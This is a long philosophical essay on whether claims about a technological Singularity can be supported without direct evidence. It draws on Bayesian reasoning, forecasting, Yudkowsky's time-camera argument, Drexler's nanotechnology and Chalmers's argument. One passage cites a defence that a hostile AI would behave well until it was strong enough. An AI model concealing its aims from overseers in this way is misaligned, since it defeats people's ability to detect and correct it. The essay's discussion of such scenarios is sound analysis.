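Cosmologists and geologists reach secure conclusions about past events that nobody saw, but future events are harder to establish. The American philosopher Carol Cleland explained this difference in papers of 2001 and 2002, drawing on what David Lewis had called the asymmetry of overdetermination in 1979. An event usually has many separate effects, and a few of them are enough to establish that it happened, whereas a few of its causes are rarely enough to establish that it will happen. A geologist who finds some of the ash and lava from an ancient eruption can infer the eruption, even if wind and water have removed the rest. To predict the next one, she would have to know the pressure below the volcano, the strength of the rock and much else, and one missing item could ruin the prediction.

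Cleland concluded that scientists who study the past should look for a "smoking gun", a trace that one explanation accounts for much better than its rivals do. Iridium, a metal that is rare in Earth's crust and common in many asteroids, was such a trace of the impact at the end of the age of dinosaurs. In nearly all of astronomy, researchers can also study traces of the past, because light takes time to reach a telescope. The lines in a star's spectrum, for example, were left years or centuries ago by atoms that absorbed some of the star's light.

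Red novae show the asymmetry between explaining a past event and predicting a future one. After V1309 Scorpii's outburst, astronomers knew where to look and established from old survey images that it had been a merging pair of stars. When they used the same kind of data and the same formula to predict the next merger, they were wrong.

Lewis's thesis is too strong as he stated it. The philosopher Adam Elga argued in 2001 that, under the exact laws of physics, a small part of the present doesn't determine the past, because a misleading trace could arise by extraordinary coincidence. Cleland doesn't need the strict version, because it is enough for her argument that such coincidences are very improbable and that traces are usually plentiful.

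A defender of Singularity forecasts can reasonably reply that a forecast works from causes rather than effects, and the causes of future events exist now. In October 2008 astronomers discovered a small asteroid, 2008 TC3, and calculated that it would hit Earth. It did so over Sudan about twenty hours later, and people recovered fragments. By September 2026 astronomers had forecast about a dozen such impacts, all of asteroids under ten metres wide, and had confirmed nearly all of them. None of the impacts had left any trace when they were forecast, yet nobody thinks the forecasts unscientific.

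A defender can add that an intelligence explosion would leave traces in its early stages, before the later ones arrived. This is fair, at least if the process isn't too abrupt. But an early trace shows only that the early stage has happened, as with KIC 9832227, whose orbit really was shortening. People would need a trace that a coming explosion explains and a levelling-off does not, and the early part of an accelerating curve usually fits both.

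### Laws, trends and the missing first case

The forecast for 2024 YR4 relied on laws of gravity that astronomers have tested on every planet and on many asteroids. NASA alone tracks more than 40,000 near-Earth asteroids, according to Discover. Forecasts of technology mostly rely on trends. People can use a law of motion to work out what would disturb an orbit and by how much, but a trend in the price of computing shows only that it has continued so far, so they need another source to learn what might stop it.

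KIC 9832227 shows that this difference doesn't always separate astronomy from technology. When astronomers work the way most technology forecasters do, they make the same kind of mistakes. The astronomers studying KIC 9832227 also extended a curve without a theory behind it, and their only earlier case, V1309 Scorpii, couldn't show how much mergers vary. The timescale *τ* was 15.29 days for V1309 Scorpii and 0.114 days for KIC 9832227, more than a hundred times shorter, and nobody knew whether that was reasonable.

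A Singularity forecast has even less evidence behind it. No one has observed an intelligence explosion, so forecasters have no counterpart to V1309 Scorpii and no past value of *r*, the ratio of one machine generation's development time to the previous generation's. They also have no equivalent of the astronomers' 569 binaries, which would be hundreds of ordinary civilisations that showed how much technological progress varies when no Singularity is approaching.

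The best reply is that scientists have predicted things before they had any examples of them. In 1783 John Michell combined Newton's law of gravity with the known speed of light and argued that a massive enough star would hold back its own light. Astronomers had no evidence of such an object until the twentieth century. In 2003 Noam Soker and Romuald Tylenda proposed that merging binaries cause red novae, five years before V1309 Scorpii flared up and gave astronomers a clear example.

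This answers the objection to the possibility claim, which can draw on physical law much as Michell did. It helps the feedback claim less, because we have no tested law for how fast research speeds up when machines do it. It hardly helps the date claim, because Michell said what could exist without saying when anyone would find it. He also had a mistaken theory of light.

Another answer, from technology forecasters, is that a trend's record can justify trust in it. In a 2016 paper, J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond tested this with cost data for 53 technologies. They extended each trend from many points in the past, as if they didn't know what came next, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. The errors grew regularly with the length of the forecast, so a forecaster can attach a tested margin of error to a statement such as "solar panels will cost half as much in ten years".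 This improves on drawing a line by eye, but it covers only the cost of a technology that already exists. A Singularity forecaster still needs another argument to get from cheap computing to superhuman intelligence.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Neptune would have moved the same way if Le Verrier had never published his calculation, but people who read a forecast about technology can act on it. After Gordon Moore predicted in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling, chip makers came to plan their research around the prediction, which helped make it true. A warning can have the opposite effect. If governments read that dangerous machines are ten years away and stop anyone from developing them, the machines won't arrive, and critics can say the warning was false.

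In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can often be correct even when people's reactions to it change the outcome. Suppose the chance of a Singularity by 2045 would be 40% if nobody published a forecast, and each percentage point in a published forecast frightens people enough to lower the real chance by half a point. Publishing 40% would make the real chance 20%, and publishing 20% would make it 30%, so both forecasts would be wrong. But a forecaster who solves *p* = 40 − *p*/2 and publishes the answer, about 26.7%, would be right.

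This works because the public in the example reacts gradually. Suppose instead that the chance is 40% unless governments impose a ban, which lowers it to 5%, and that they impose the ban only if the forecast is above 30%. Any forecast above 30% then lowers the chance to 5%, and any other forecast leaves it at 40%, so no published figure is correct. Even when people react gradually, forecasting is harder in practice than in the example because real forecasters don't know how people will react.

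Astronomers now face some of this difficulty too, because a forecast of an impact can prompt action that prevents it. Micheli and colleagues describe planetary defence as everything from the discovery of an asteroid to action against a confirmed impact. In September 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid, Dimorphos, and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour. If the impact odds for 2024 YR4 had kept rising, space agencies might have tried to deflect it. Had they succeeded, the asteroid would have missed even if the forecast of an impact had been correct.

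Deflecting the asteroid wouldn't have made the forecast unscientific. The forecast would have been that the asteroid would hit Earth if nobody interfered, and astronomers could still have calculated afterwards where it would have gone without the deflection. People who forecast the Singularity can add the same condition, but if a ban stopped AI developers, nobody could calculate afterwards what they would have built.

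The problem doesn't affect the possibility claim, since whether people *can* build a machine doesn't depend on whether they choose to. Nor does it affect most of the feedback claim, which describes what happens to progress once AI systems improve AI, regardless of who uses them or why. It fully affects the date claim, because "by 2045" is a forecast about machines and also about investors, voters and governments who may have read it. A careful forecaster would therefore add conditions, for example that spending on computing keeps growing and no government stops the largest projects. If a government does stop them, 2045 can pass without a Singularity and nobody will learn whether the conditional forecast was right.

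## How much can indirect evidence prove?

Indirect evidence can't prove a Singularity claim the way a mathematician proves a theorem, but it can make the claim more or less probable. Bayes' theorem, named after the eighteenth-century English minister Thomas Bayes, gives the size of the change. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9. The theorem is then a single multiplication:

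posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the claim's odds before considering the evidence, and the posterior odds are its odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of the evidence if the claim is false.

### Evidence counted twice

Suppose someone gives an intelligence explosion by 2045 a 10% chance. A survey then finds that most AI researchers expect one by that date. If the chance of such a result is 60% when an explosion is coming and 20% when it isn't, the likelihood ratio is 3. The odds rise from 1:9 to 3:9, which is a probability of 25%. Next, a panel of professional forecasters reaches the same conclusion, and its record suggests the same two probabilities. Multiplying by 3 again gives odds of 9:9, or 50%.

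The second multiplication is correct only if the forecasters reached their verdict independently of the survey. Suppose instead that they had read it and mostly followed it, agreeing with a survey like this one 90% of the time if an explosion is coming and 75% of the time if it isn't. The second likelihood ratio is then 90/75, or 1.2, and the final probability is about 29%. Taken alone, the panel's verdict is as strong as the survey, but after the survey it raises the probability by less than four percentage points instead of twenty-five.

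The error grows quickly. If ten polls each have a likelihood ratio of 3 and are independent, together they multiply the odds by about 59,000 and take the same person from 10% to 99.98%. If nine of them copy the first, the correct probability is still 25%. Arguments for the Singularity often risk this error. For example, charts of processor speed, memory size and the price of computing all show rapid improvement, but all three improve largely because engineers keep making transistors smaller.

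The prior matters just as much. Someone who starts at 0.1% and accepts the survey and the panel as independent evidence ends at 0.9%, while the person who started at 10% ends at 50%, though both have calculated correctly. Astronomers can base a prior for an asteroid impact on the number of asteroids and the craters they have left, but forecasters of the Singularity have no such record.

### Five premises at 80%

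Most arguments for the Singularity depend on several premises all being true. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion by 2045 might hold that machines of human-level intelligence are possible, that people will build one in time, that it will be able to do AI research, that each generation will arrive faster than the last, and that the gains won't shrink to nothing. If these premises are independent and each has a probability of 0.8, the probability that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. A weakest-link rule, which treats a conclusion as being as strong as its least certain premise, would give 0.8, so two people who agree about every premise could still disagree about whether the conclusion is likely because they combine the premises differently.

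For probabilities, multiplication is the right rule when the premises are independent. The weakest link gives only an upper limit, because five claims can't be more likely to be true together than the least likely of them is alone. They reach that limit only if the others are true whenever the weakest one is. If we know nothing about how the premises are related, the probability that all five are true could be anything from 0 to 0.8. (It is 0 if their five 20% chances of failure never overlap and so use up the whole 100%.)

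The weakest-link rule makes more sense where people grade beliefs in words, such as "certain", "beyond reasonable doubt" and "probable", because they can't multiply words. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord and his colleagues apply it this way to the Singularity. The rule suits a short argument with one doubtful step but fails in a long argument. For example, in a lottery with a thousand tickets and one guaranteed winner, each ticket will almost certainly lose, so the rule implies that they will almost certainly all lose, which is false.

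But a sceptic can abuse multiplication to make almost any forecast look hopeless, by dividing it into enough steps and giving each a modest probability. Each step needs the probability it has *if the earlier steps have already succeeded*, which is often much higher. For example, if people have built a human-level machine, it can quite likely do AI research. If the first premise has a probability of 0.8 and each later one has 0.95 given those before it, the product is about 0.65, nearly twice 0.33.

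A conclusion can also be true when an argument for it has a false premise, since another argument may support it. If two independent arguments each have a 33% chance of having only true premises, the conclusion has a probability of at least 55%. Anyone who relies on this calculation has to show that the arguments are independent, or they may count the same evidence twice.

### The missing time camera

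Some sceptics dismiss the idea of a machine more intelligent than people without examining the premises, simply because nobody has ever seen one. In 2010, Eliezer Yudkowsky answered that sceptics are entitled to arguments and to whatever evidence people can obtain, but not to a particular proof that nobody could have yet even if the claim were true.

He accepted the rule that makes the demand look reasonable. If seeing something would raise the probability of a claim, then not seeing it must lower that probability, because the prior is a weighted average of the claim's probabilities after each outcome. A film of apes evolving into humans would support the theory of evolution, so the lack of one seems to count against it, at least slightly.

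Yudkowsky imagined a time camera that can film the distant past. Let *E* be the claim that humans evolved, *C* the claim that we have such a camera, and *V* the claim that we have the film. His derivation has five steps.

1. *P*(*V* | *E*, *C*) is close to 1 and *P*(*V* | not *E*, *C*) is close to 0. With a camera, we would have the film if humans evolved and not otherwise.
2. So *P*(*E* | not *V*, *C*) is close to 0. People who had a camera and still had no film should give up the theory.
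3. *P*(*V* | *E*, not *C*) and *P*(*V* | not *E*, not *C*) are both 0. Without a camera there is no film, whether or not humans evolved.
4. So *P*(*E* | not *V*, not *C*) = *P*(*E* | not *C*). The film is certain to be missing either way, which makes the likelihood ratio 1.
5. *P*(*E* | not *C*) = *P*(*E*), because natural selection doesn't need cameras.

Once we know that no time camera exists, the lack of a film is not evidence for or against evolution. Statisticians say that the camera's absence "screens off" the film's absence. Suppose someone gives evolution and the camera each a 50% chance, independently. If they learn only that there is no film, they should lower the probability of evolution to one third, because this rules out the quarter of cases in which evolution is true and the camera exists. If they then learn that there is no camera, the probability of evolution returns to 50%.

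Yudkowsky applied this reasoning to cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future doctors can revive them. Revival would probably need molecular nanotechnology, machines that build things molecule by molecule. We don't have such machines, so nobody could revive a frozen patient today even if cryonics works, and the lack of revivals isn't evidence against it. Similarly, he thought critics of nanotechnology should answer physical calculations such as Eric Drexler's instead of asking for a working machine.

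He wrote only a few lines on AI. He called it irrational to insist on seeing a complete artificial general intelligence before admitting that anyone should work on making one safe. He conceded that the case was "not precisely analogous" and left the details as an exercise for the reader.

The exercise is harder here because step 5 no longer holds exactly. Evolution doesn't depend on cameras, but cryonics does depend on nanotechnology, and the claim that human-level AI is possible is about the machine that is missing. Suppose researchers had a 20% chance of building human-level AI by now if it is possible, and no chance if it is impossible. Their failure then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8, and someone who began 90% sure of the possibility claim should drop to about 88%. The failure is therefore very weak evidence against the claim, though it should lower the confidence of someone who had expected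 early success by more.

One reader replied to Yudkowsky that demands for particular evidence can still be useful. If a sceptic of evolution asks to see a dog give birth to a cat, a biologist learns that the sceptic has misunderstood the theory, which rules that out. Asking people what would convince them reveals these mistakes.

### Homeopathy and snake oil

A critic could object that a believer in homeopathy might use the same excuse. Yudkowsky addressed this comparison in *Undiscriminating Skepticism*, also from 2010, and found two differences between homeopathy and AI. The first is how plausible each was before any direct test. Homeopathy can work only if much of what we know about physics is wrong, whereas AI can be impossible only if we have missed something important about neurons and the evolution of intelligence, since nothing we know about either suggests that thinking needs more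 than ordinary matter.

Homeopathy and superhuman AI also differ in what we should expect to see by now. Doctors can compare patients given a homeopathic remedy with patients given a placebo. If homeopathy worked, trials would show it, so their failure to show it is strong evidence against it. If the chance that trials find no effect is 5% when the remedy works and 95% when it doesn't, the likelihood ratio is 1 to 19. Nobody can run a comparable test of whether superhuman AI is possible, so Yudkowsky called its absence "only weak evidence of absence". That is more careful than his time-camera argument, which he headed with the claim that missing proof of this kind is *not even* weak evidence. The more careful claim is right for AI, as the drop from 90% to 88% illustrates.

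Yudkowsky had explained the general rule in *When Science Can't Help*. Missing evidence counts against a claim only as far as we could have expected to find it. If snake oil cured cancer, doctors would be reporting amazing recoveries, so the lack of such reports counts against it. But fossils form so rarely that a gap in the fossil record is only weak evidence against evolution. He also separated claims that have failed a test from claims that have never been tested. If 57% of patients recover with a drug and 56% without it, the drug has been tested and does little or nothing. "Not proven" is the right verdict for an untested claim, but Yudkowsky complained that people hear it as a rejection.

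In the same essay he asked for a new verdict, "indirectly supported", for parts of evolutionary psychology that psychologists can't test separately but that help them form hypotheses they can test. He did not apply it to AI or cryonics, and it fits claims about the Singularity only if they also help form testable hypotheses. A theory doesn't gain support just by being attached to a successful one. Every test of Newton's laws is also, in a sense, a test of "Newton's laws are true and there is life on Venus", yet no such test makes life on Venus more probable. The untested part has to contribute to the predictions that come true. Faster chips therefore don't support the feedback claim just because Vinge and Kurzweil include both in the same account.

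Yudkowsky's rule applies to sceptics as well. As he recalled it, the US Air Force's UFO investigation, Project Blue Book, once explained a sighting of an experimental aircraft as the planet Venus. Yudkowsky doesn't believe in alien visitors, but investigators who would explain away a real aircraft would presumably explain away a real spaceship too, so their reports have a likelihood ratio close to 1. The same goes for commentators who call every new technology hype and those who call every new AI model the start of the Singularity.

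### Shelter for false claims

The time-camera argument only removes an objection. If someone gives the Singularity claim a probability of 2% and then learns that the lack of a superhuman machine is no evidence against it, the probability is still 2%. Yudkowsky came close to admitting this at the end of *Undiscriminating Skepticism*, where he wrote that people can also be bad sceptics about false beliefs, so their mistakes hardly establish that a belief is true.

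The argument also works for false claims. Suppose someone says that in the year 3000 a machine will bring everyone in every cemetery back to life. Nobody could demonstrate this today even if it were true, so the lack of a demonstration isn't evidence against it. The reasoning is the same as it was for evolution. The claim is still incredible because its prior probability is very low. The information in those brains is gone, and nobody has suggested how a machine could recover it. Fossils, anatomy and DNA strongly support evolution, and would do so even if nobody had ever thought of a time camera. A defender of the Singularity claim needs evidence of that kind, and can't get it by explaining why other evidence is missing.

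People who make a claim usually decide what it predicts for the present, so they have an incentive to protect it by deciding that it predicts nothing. S.K. defends Yudkowsky and Soares in this way, arguing that a hostile AI would behave well until it was strong enough. This may be correct. But each time a defender explains that some observation was not to be expected, the claim becomes harder to refute and also harder to support, because an observation can support a claim only if a different result would have counted against it.

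### A request for the figures

In August 2010, a few months after Yudkowsky's time-camera argument, a member of the online forum he had founded asked whether to believe the Singularity Institute, the research charity where Yudkowsky worked. The member was a sympathetic donor, but he couldn't find the data behind the institute's probability estimates, or any peer review or outside check. He worried that the institute had built a "castle in the air", in which each estimate rested on other estimates. He thought consistent arguments without evidence were no better than fiction. He also asked why people such as Vinge and Kurzweil, who knew the same arguments, weren't alarmed.

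Some replies repeated the time-camera argument. One member told him that experiments are not the only kind of evidence, and that nobody sane would run an experiment that might destroy the world. On this argument, he wasn't entitled to see a machine more intelligent than people, because none existed. These replies missed most of his request, which was for the variables, the formulas and a worked estimate. The institute could have supplied those without building anything. An organisation that asks for donations based on a probability can reasonably be expected to show how it got the number.

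Another member objected that the claims seemed to depend on long chains of reasoning, so each step would have to be nearly certain for the conclusion to be likely. He suggested that Yudkowsky might answer that his reasoning was a web, which can survive the loss of a few threads.

Yudkowsky said that the positive arguments were short, and that the discussion was long because it had to answer other people's mistakes. He called his main claims "antipredictions", meaning claims that sound bold only because people start with a narrow idea of what is likely. For example, he argued that most possible artificial minds would not happen to think at human speed, and that slow ones that never speed up don't matter, so we should expect to deal with fast ones. He used similar reasoning to argue that most possible minds would not share human values.

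This is a real argument, and it doesn't need a long chain of reasoning, but its weak point is the word "most". Claiming that most possible minds are fast or unfriendly requires deciding how to count minds, then treating the one that engineers build as a random pick. Engineers actually choose designs that people want to use and reject a great many others. One critic in the thread objected to the claim about speed by citing a general form of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design under which the part of a task that doesn't get faster limits the total gain. If experiments take up half the time people need for a research project, a machine that thinks a thousand times faster than a person but can't hurry the experiments will finish the project only about twice as fast.

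### When nobody can find an alternative

Scientists, too, sometimes lack the kind of evidence the forum member had asked for. String theory, which describes particles as tiny vibrating strings, makes its distinctive predictions at energies far beyond the reach of any existing particle accelerator. Some physicists trust it anyway, partly because nobody has found an alternative. In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) set out to prove that failing to find an alternative can be a legitimate reason to trust a theory.

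Dawid and colleagues take a hypothesis *H* and let *T* be the claim that *H* agrees with all past and future observations. *F* is the fact that scientists have searched hard for an alternative to *H* and found none. Because *F* is a fact about scientists rather than particles, *H* doesn't predict it. Dawid and colleagues instead connect *F* to *T* through *Y*, the unknown number of alternatives that exist, whether or not anyone has thought of them. If few alternatives exist, scientists are more likely to find none, and *T* is more likely to be true.

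The proof needs five assumptions:

- Once we know how many alternatives exist, the failure to find one tells us nothing more about whether *H* is right.
- The difficulty of the problem, *D*, is independent of the number of alternatives.
- More alternatives never make a failed search more likely, and a harder problem never makes it less likely.
- More alternatives never make *H* more likely to be right.
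- For at least two numbers of alternatives that we consider possible, the larger one makes a failed search and the truth of *H* both strictly less likely.

From these it follows that *P*(*T* | *F*) is greater than *P*(*T*). The heart of the proof is a sum over pairs of possible numbers of alternatives, *i* and *k*. Each term contains the product

(*tᵢ* − *tₖ*)(*fᵢ* − *fₖ*)

where *tᵢ* is the probability that *H* is right if there are *i* alternatives, and *fᵢ* is the probability of a failed search in that case, at a given level of difficulty. If *i* is the smaller number, neither bracket is negative. If *i* is the larger, neither is positive. The product is never negative, and the last assumption makes at least one term positive. Dawid and colleagues extend the result to people who think there may be infinitely many alternatives, as long as they aren't certain of it.

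The theorem shows that the probability rises, but not by how much. Suppose there are equally likely to be no alternatives or nine. *H* has an 80% chance of being right if there are none and a 20% chance if there are nine. Suppose also that the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. If there are nine alternatives, scientists fail to find one 20% of the time when the problem is easy and 90% of the time when it is hard. A failed search raises the probability that *H* is right from 50% to 59%, but it also raises the probability that the problem is hard from 50% to 61%. Dawid and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Scientists may have found no alternative because none exists, or because they aren't yet good enough to find one.

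One proposed way to judge whether a theory has few alternatives is to look at the record of similar theories. If earlier theories from the same research programme kept making correct predictions, they probably had few alternatives, and scientists can expect the next theory to have few as well. From the 1980s, particle physicists were confident that some form of the Higgs mechanism, which gives particles their mass, had to be right, because nothing else fitted the data. They were less confident in any particular version of it. In 2012 experimenters at CERN found a Higgs particle.

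*Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023) warns that there may be an alternative nobody has conceived. In 1859 no astronomer could have listed Einstein's theory of gravity as an alternative to the planet Vulcan. For this reason, supporters of the argument want at least one other piece of supporting evidence, either a record of success like that of particle physics or an unexpected success in explaining something the theory wasn't designed for. *No alternative to proliferation* (2017) adds that cautious scientists rarely claim that there is no alternative. They say that a theory is the best available or, with some disappointment, that it is the only one left. The paper treats encouraging scientists to develop rival theories as more reliable than pointing out that none exist.

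Philosophers have also criticized the proof. Herzberg (2014), in *A note on "The no alternatives argument"*, singles out the assumption that difficulty and the number of alternatives are independent, and proves a more general version of the theorem. Tushar Menon has argued that the argument makes a significant difference only with implausible priors for the number of alternatives. Dawid replies in *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* that the necessary priors are plausible in a successful research field.

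The most basic objection comes from van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.’s [2015] No Alternatives Argument*. An empiricist, who thinks that only observations of a theory's own subject can support it, has no reason to accept the proof's assumption that fewer alternatives make *H* more likely. Scientists don't pick theories at random, so having fewer to pick from is irrelevant. Accepting the assumption already means accepting that a theory can be supported without direct tests, so the proof won't persuade anyone who rejects such support.

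Van Basshuysen also offers a counterexample with ten equally likely hypotheses, the first five of which share a background assumption. When scientists rule out the first, the shared assumption becomes less likely, so he concludes that the other four hypotheses that share it should fall slightly below their original 10%. But ordinary conditioning raises all nine remaining hypotheses to 11%, which already accounts for the drop in the assumption's probability. By adjusting for that drop again, he double-counts the evidence, and his nine probabilities add up to slightly more than 1. He is still right that *H* can become less likely when a rival is ruled out, if the finding that rules out the rival also casts doubt on *H*.

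Among claims about the Singularity, the argument supports the possibility claim most, because despite much effort nobody has produced a well-supported account on which thinking requires something no machine could have. It hardly applies to the feedback claim, because progress could instead speed up for a while and then level off. For the date claim, every other date is an alternative. Forecasters also lack a research programme whose earlier predictions of this kind came true. Dawid and colleagues see the same problem in philosophy, where theories have no record of empirical tests, so nobody can say how strongly a failed search for alternatives supports a theory.

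### Black holes in the laboratory

Physicists have also tried to support a claim they can't test directly by testing it on something similar. In 1974 Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes should glow faintly. A black hole with the mass of the Sun would have a temperature of about 60 billionths of a degree above absolute zero, while the radiation left over from the Big Bang keeps the space around it at 2.7 degrees. No existing telescope could detect this glow.

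In 1981 the physicist William Unruh noticed that sound in a moving fluid obeys the same equations as light near a black hole. If the fluid accelerates past the speed of sound, sound beyond that boundary can't travel back upstream, just as light can't escape from inside a black hole. Hawking's calculation implies that the boundary should give off a faint hiss of sound. Jeff Steinhauer and his colleagues made such a boundary in a gas of extremely cold rubidium atoms. In 2016 Steinhauer reported pairs of sound waves of the expected kind, although some physicists disputed his analysis. In 2019 his group reported that the temperature of the emitted sound matched the prediction.

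The philosophers Radin Dardashti, Karim Thébault and Eric Winsberg argue that experiments like this can support Hawking's claim about real black holes. Their argument relies on more than the shared equations. Hawking's calculation traces the glow back to waves so short that nobody knows whether his equations apply to them. Fluids have a similar problem, because the equations for sound fail at lengths close to the distance between atoms. In 2005 Unruh and Ralf Schützhold showed theoretically that, under fairly broad conditions, the effect should hardly depend on what happens at such short lengths. If an experiment finds the effect in a fluid, where the equations are known to fail, that supports the idea that the effect generally occurs despite such failures, including in black holes.

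Karen Crowther, Niels Linnemann and Christian Wüthrich reply that this assumes what it needs to show. Whether real black holes meet those conditions is part of the question, and an experiment on rubidium can't settle it. A Bayesian who thinks the two systems might behave alike can count the experiment as some support, but how much depends on how likely they thought this beforehand. Suppose the experiment raises confidence in the effect in fluids from 60% to 95%. Someone who also began at 60% for black holes should rise to about 78% if they give a 50% chance that the two behave alike, but should stay very close to 60% if they give a 1% chance.

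Kirchhoff studied sodium in Heidelberg and inferred that the Sun contains sodium too. His inference had the same gap, but later discoveries confirmed it. Physicists have no such confirmation for black holes.

Experiments that measure how much present models speed up AI research could serve as analogue experiments for the feedback claim. Extending their results to superhuman machines would also require an argument like Unruh and Schützhold's. It would have to show why the ratio *r* between one generation's development time and the previous one's hardly depends on how capable the machines already are. Good's argument doesn't show this, and there is reason to doubt that *r* is so stable, since researchers tend to solve the easier problems first.

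## What can be inferred about a technology nobody has built?

People who argue about the Singularity reason from physical law, from premises about intelligence, and from past trends. Physical law can show that a machine is possible long before anyone knows how to make it. Philosophers use premises about intelligence to argue that one such machine would lead to an intelligence explosion, and forecasters use trends to predict when it will happen.

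### Rockets on paper

In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a schoolteacher in provincial Russia, published an equation for the speed a rocket can gain:

Δ*v* = *vₑ* ln(*m*₀/*m*₁)

Here Δ*v* is the gain in speed, *vₑ* is the speed of the exhaust, *m*₀ is the rocket's mass with its fuel and *m*₁ is its mass once the fuel has gone. Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres per second, including the speed lost to gravity and air resistance. Gunpowder exhaust leaves at roughly 1 kilometre per second, so a gunpowder rocket would have to weigh about 12,000 times as much at launch as in orbit. Tsiolkovsky proposed liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen. Their exhaust reaches about 4.4 kilometres per second, which lowers the ratio to 8.5. A rocket with that ratio is hard to build but not absurd, and he later showed that dropping empty stages makes it easier.

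Nobody could build such a rocket in 1903, but in 1957 a rocket burning kerosene and liquid oxygen put Sputnik into orbit. Eric Drexler, the engineer whose calculations Yudkowsky wanted critics of nanotechnology to answer, treats Tsiolkovsky's work as a model of what he calls exploratory engineering. An exploratory engineer uses only well-tested physical laws, describes a design in enough detail to calculate how it would perform, and leaves wide margins wherever a quantity is uncertain. The margins can be much wider than a manufacturer would accept, because nobody has to sell the machine. Such a design shows that machines at least this good are possible, even if no one yet has the tools to make one.

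A single workable design shows that a technology is possible, but showing that it is impossible requires ruling out every design. In 1941 the Canadian astronomer J. W. Campbell calculated that a rocket able to carry one pound to the Moon and back would weigh a million tons at launch. His result applied only to an inefficient rocket. The Saturn V, which took three men to the Moon, weighed about 3,000 tons.

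Tsiolkovsky's physics was right all along, but his equation has no term for the date, so he couldn't use it to choose between guesses about when space travel would happen. For decades he supposed that trips to Mars were many hundreds of years away. In a May Day speech in the 1930s, he said he now believed many of his listeners would live to see the first journey beyond the atmosphere, and they did.

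The possibility claim can also draw on physics. Signals travel along nerve fibres at no more than about 120 metres per second, and signals in wires and optical fibres are more than a million times faster, so a machine that did what a brain does, but much faster, would break no known physical law. Tsiolkovsky could calculate a rocket's performance from its design, but nobody has an equation that gives a computer's intelligence from its speed. The human brain partly makes up for this by showing that ordinary matter can produce human-level intelligence. There is no example or equation for anything above that level, apart from the same thinking done faster.

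### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Drexler himself mainly applied the method to molecular manufacturing, a much more controversial use than rockets. In *Nanosystems* (1992), he described tiny machines, which he had earlier called assemblers, that would hold reactive molecules and press them into place, building a product with nearly every atom where the designer wants it.

One obvious worry is that heat would shake such a machine too much for it to work. Physics gives the typical size of the shaking as

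*σ* = √(*k_BT*/*k_s*)

where *k_B* is Boltzmann's constant, *T* the absolute temperature and *k_s* the stiffness of the arm. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre trembles by about 0.02 nanometres, roughly a seventh of the distance between two bonded carbon atoms. If the errors follow a bell curve, the arm will be off by more than 0.1 nanometres about once in a million placements. This is exploratory engineering at its best, because the law is secure and the designer can make the arm stiffer if the margin looks thin.

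Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering a new form of carbon, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that assemblers could never work. He said that to control a chemical reaction, an assembler would have to control all the atoms around the reaction site, perhaps a dozen, and that many atomic fingers wouldn't fit in the space. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. He also described a "sticky fingers" problem, in which the fingers would bond with the atoms they were carrying and fail to let go.

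Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes, the structures in cells that assemble proteins, have no fingers either, yet they bring molecules together in the right positions. In their 2003 debate in *Chemical & Engineering News*, Smalley accepted the comparison but objected that enzymes and ribosomes work in water, so an assembler like them could make only the sorts of things that living cells make, not steel or silicon crystals. (Chemists had known since the 1980s that some enzymes work in other liquids.) Drexler answered that his machines would work without any liquid, with mechanical guidance replacing the random motion that brings molecules together in a cell. Smalley thought that pushing two molecules together isn't enough to make them react as intended.

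His first objection had the same fault as Campbell's calculation, since it ruled out a design that Drexler hadn't proposed. His objection about chemistry is better. A designer can allow for uncertain stiffness by making an arm thicker, but can't add a comparable margin to a reaction that may produce the wrong molecule.

Experiments have shown that some single steps are possible. In 1999 Wilson Ho and Hyojune Lee bonded one carbon monoxide molecule to one iron atom with the tip of a microscope, and in 2003 a group in Osaka pulled a single silicon atom out of a surface and put one back by mechanical force alone. Both groups worked slowly, at very low temperatures, and an assembler would have to repeat such steps a huge number of times. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict which reactions assemblers could carry out, how fast,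 or with how many errors.

Drexler popularised the molecular assembler in 1986, and nobody has built one. This is evidence against predictions that one would exist by now, but only weak evidence that assemblers are impossible, just as the lack of a satellite in 1943 was no argument against Tsiolkovsky's claim that rockets could reach orbit. Exploratory engineers can overreach when they go beyond what they can calculate, and claims about a superhuman mind depend heavily on quantities they can't calculate.

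### Chalmers's three premises

Physics also does not settle what a machine of human-level intelligence would lead to. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers rewrote Good's argument so that a critic would have to say which step is wrong. He uses "AI" for artificial intelligence of at least human level, "AI+" for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse.

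1. AI will exist one day.
2. Once it exists, AI+ will follow.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow.

Chalmers concludes that AI++ will arrive. He allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others, and he adds the condition "absent defeaters" to every line of the argument, including the conclusion. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban, or a lack of interest. Chalmers doesn't count every obstacle as a defeater, because the conclusion would then be only that the Singularity will happen unless something prevents it.

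Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it closely, and that a close enough emulation would behave as intelligently as the brain does. Penrose thinks the brain uses processes no computer can reproduce, but Chalmers answers that engineers could build a machine that uses those processes too. He sets Searle's objection aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour. He also argues that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, engineers should be able to.

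The second premise depends on how people reach human-level AI. If they use a method they can extend, such as improving algorithms, the same method should take them further. Having children, by contrast, routinely produces human-level intelligence, but parents can't extend that method to produce a superhuman child. A direct copy of a brain might also be difficult to improve.

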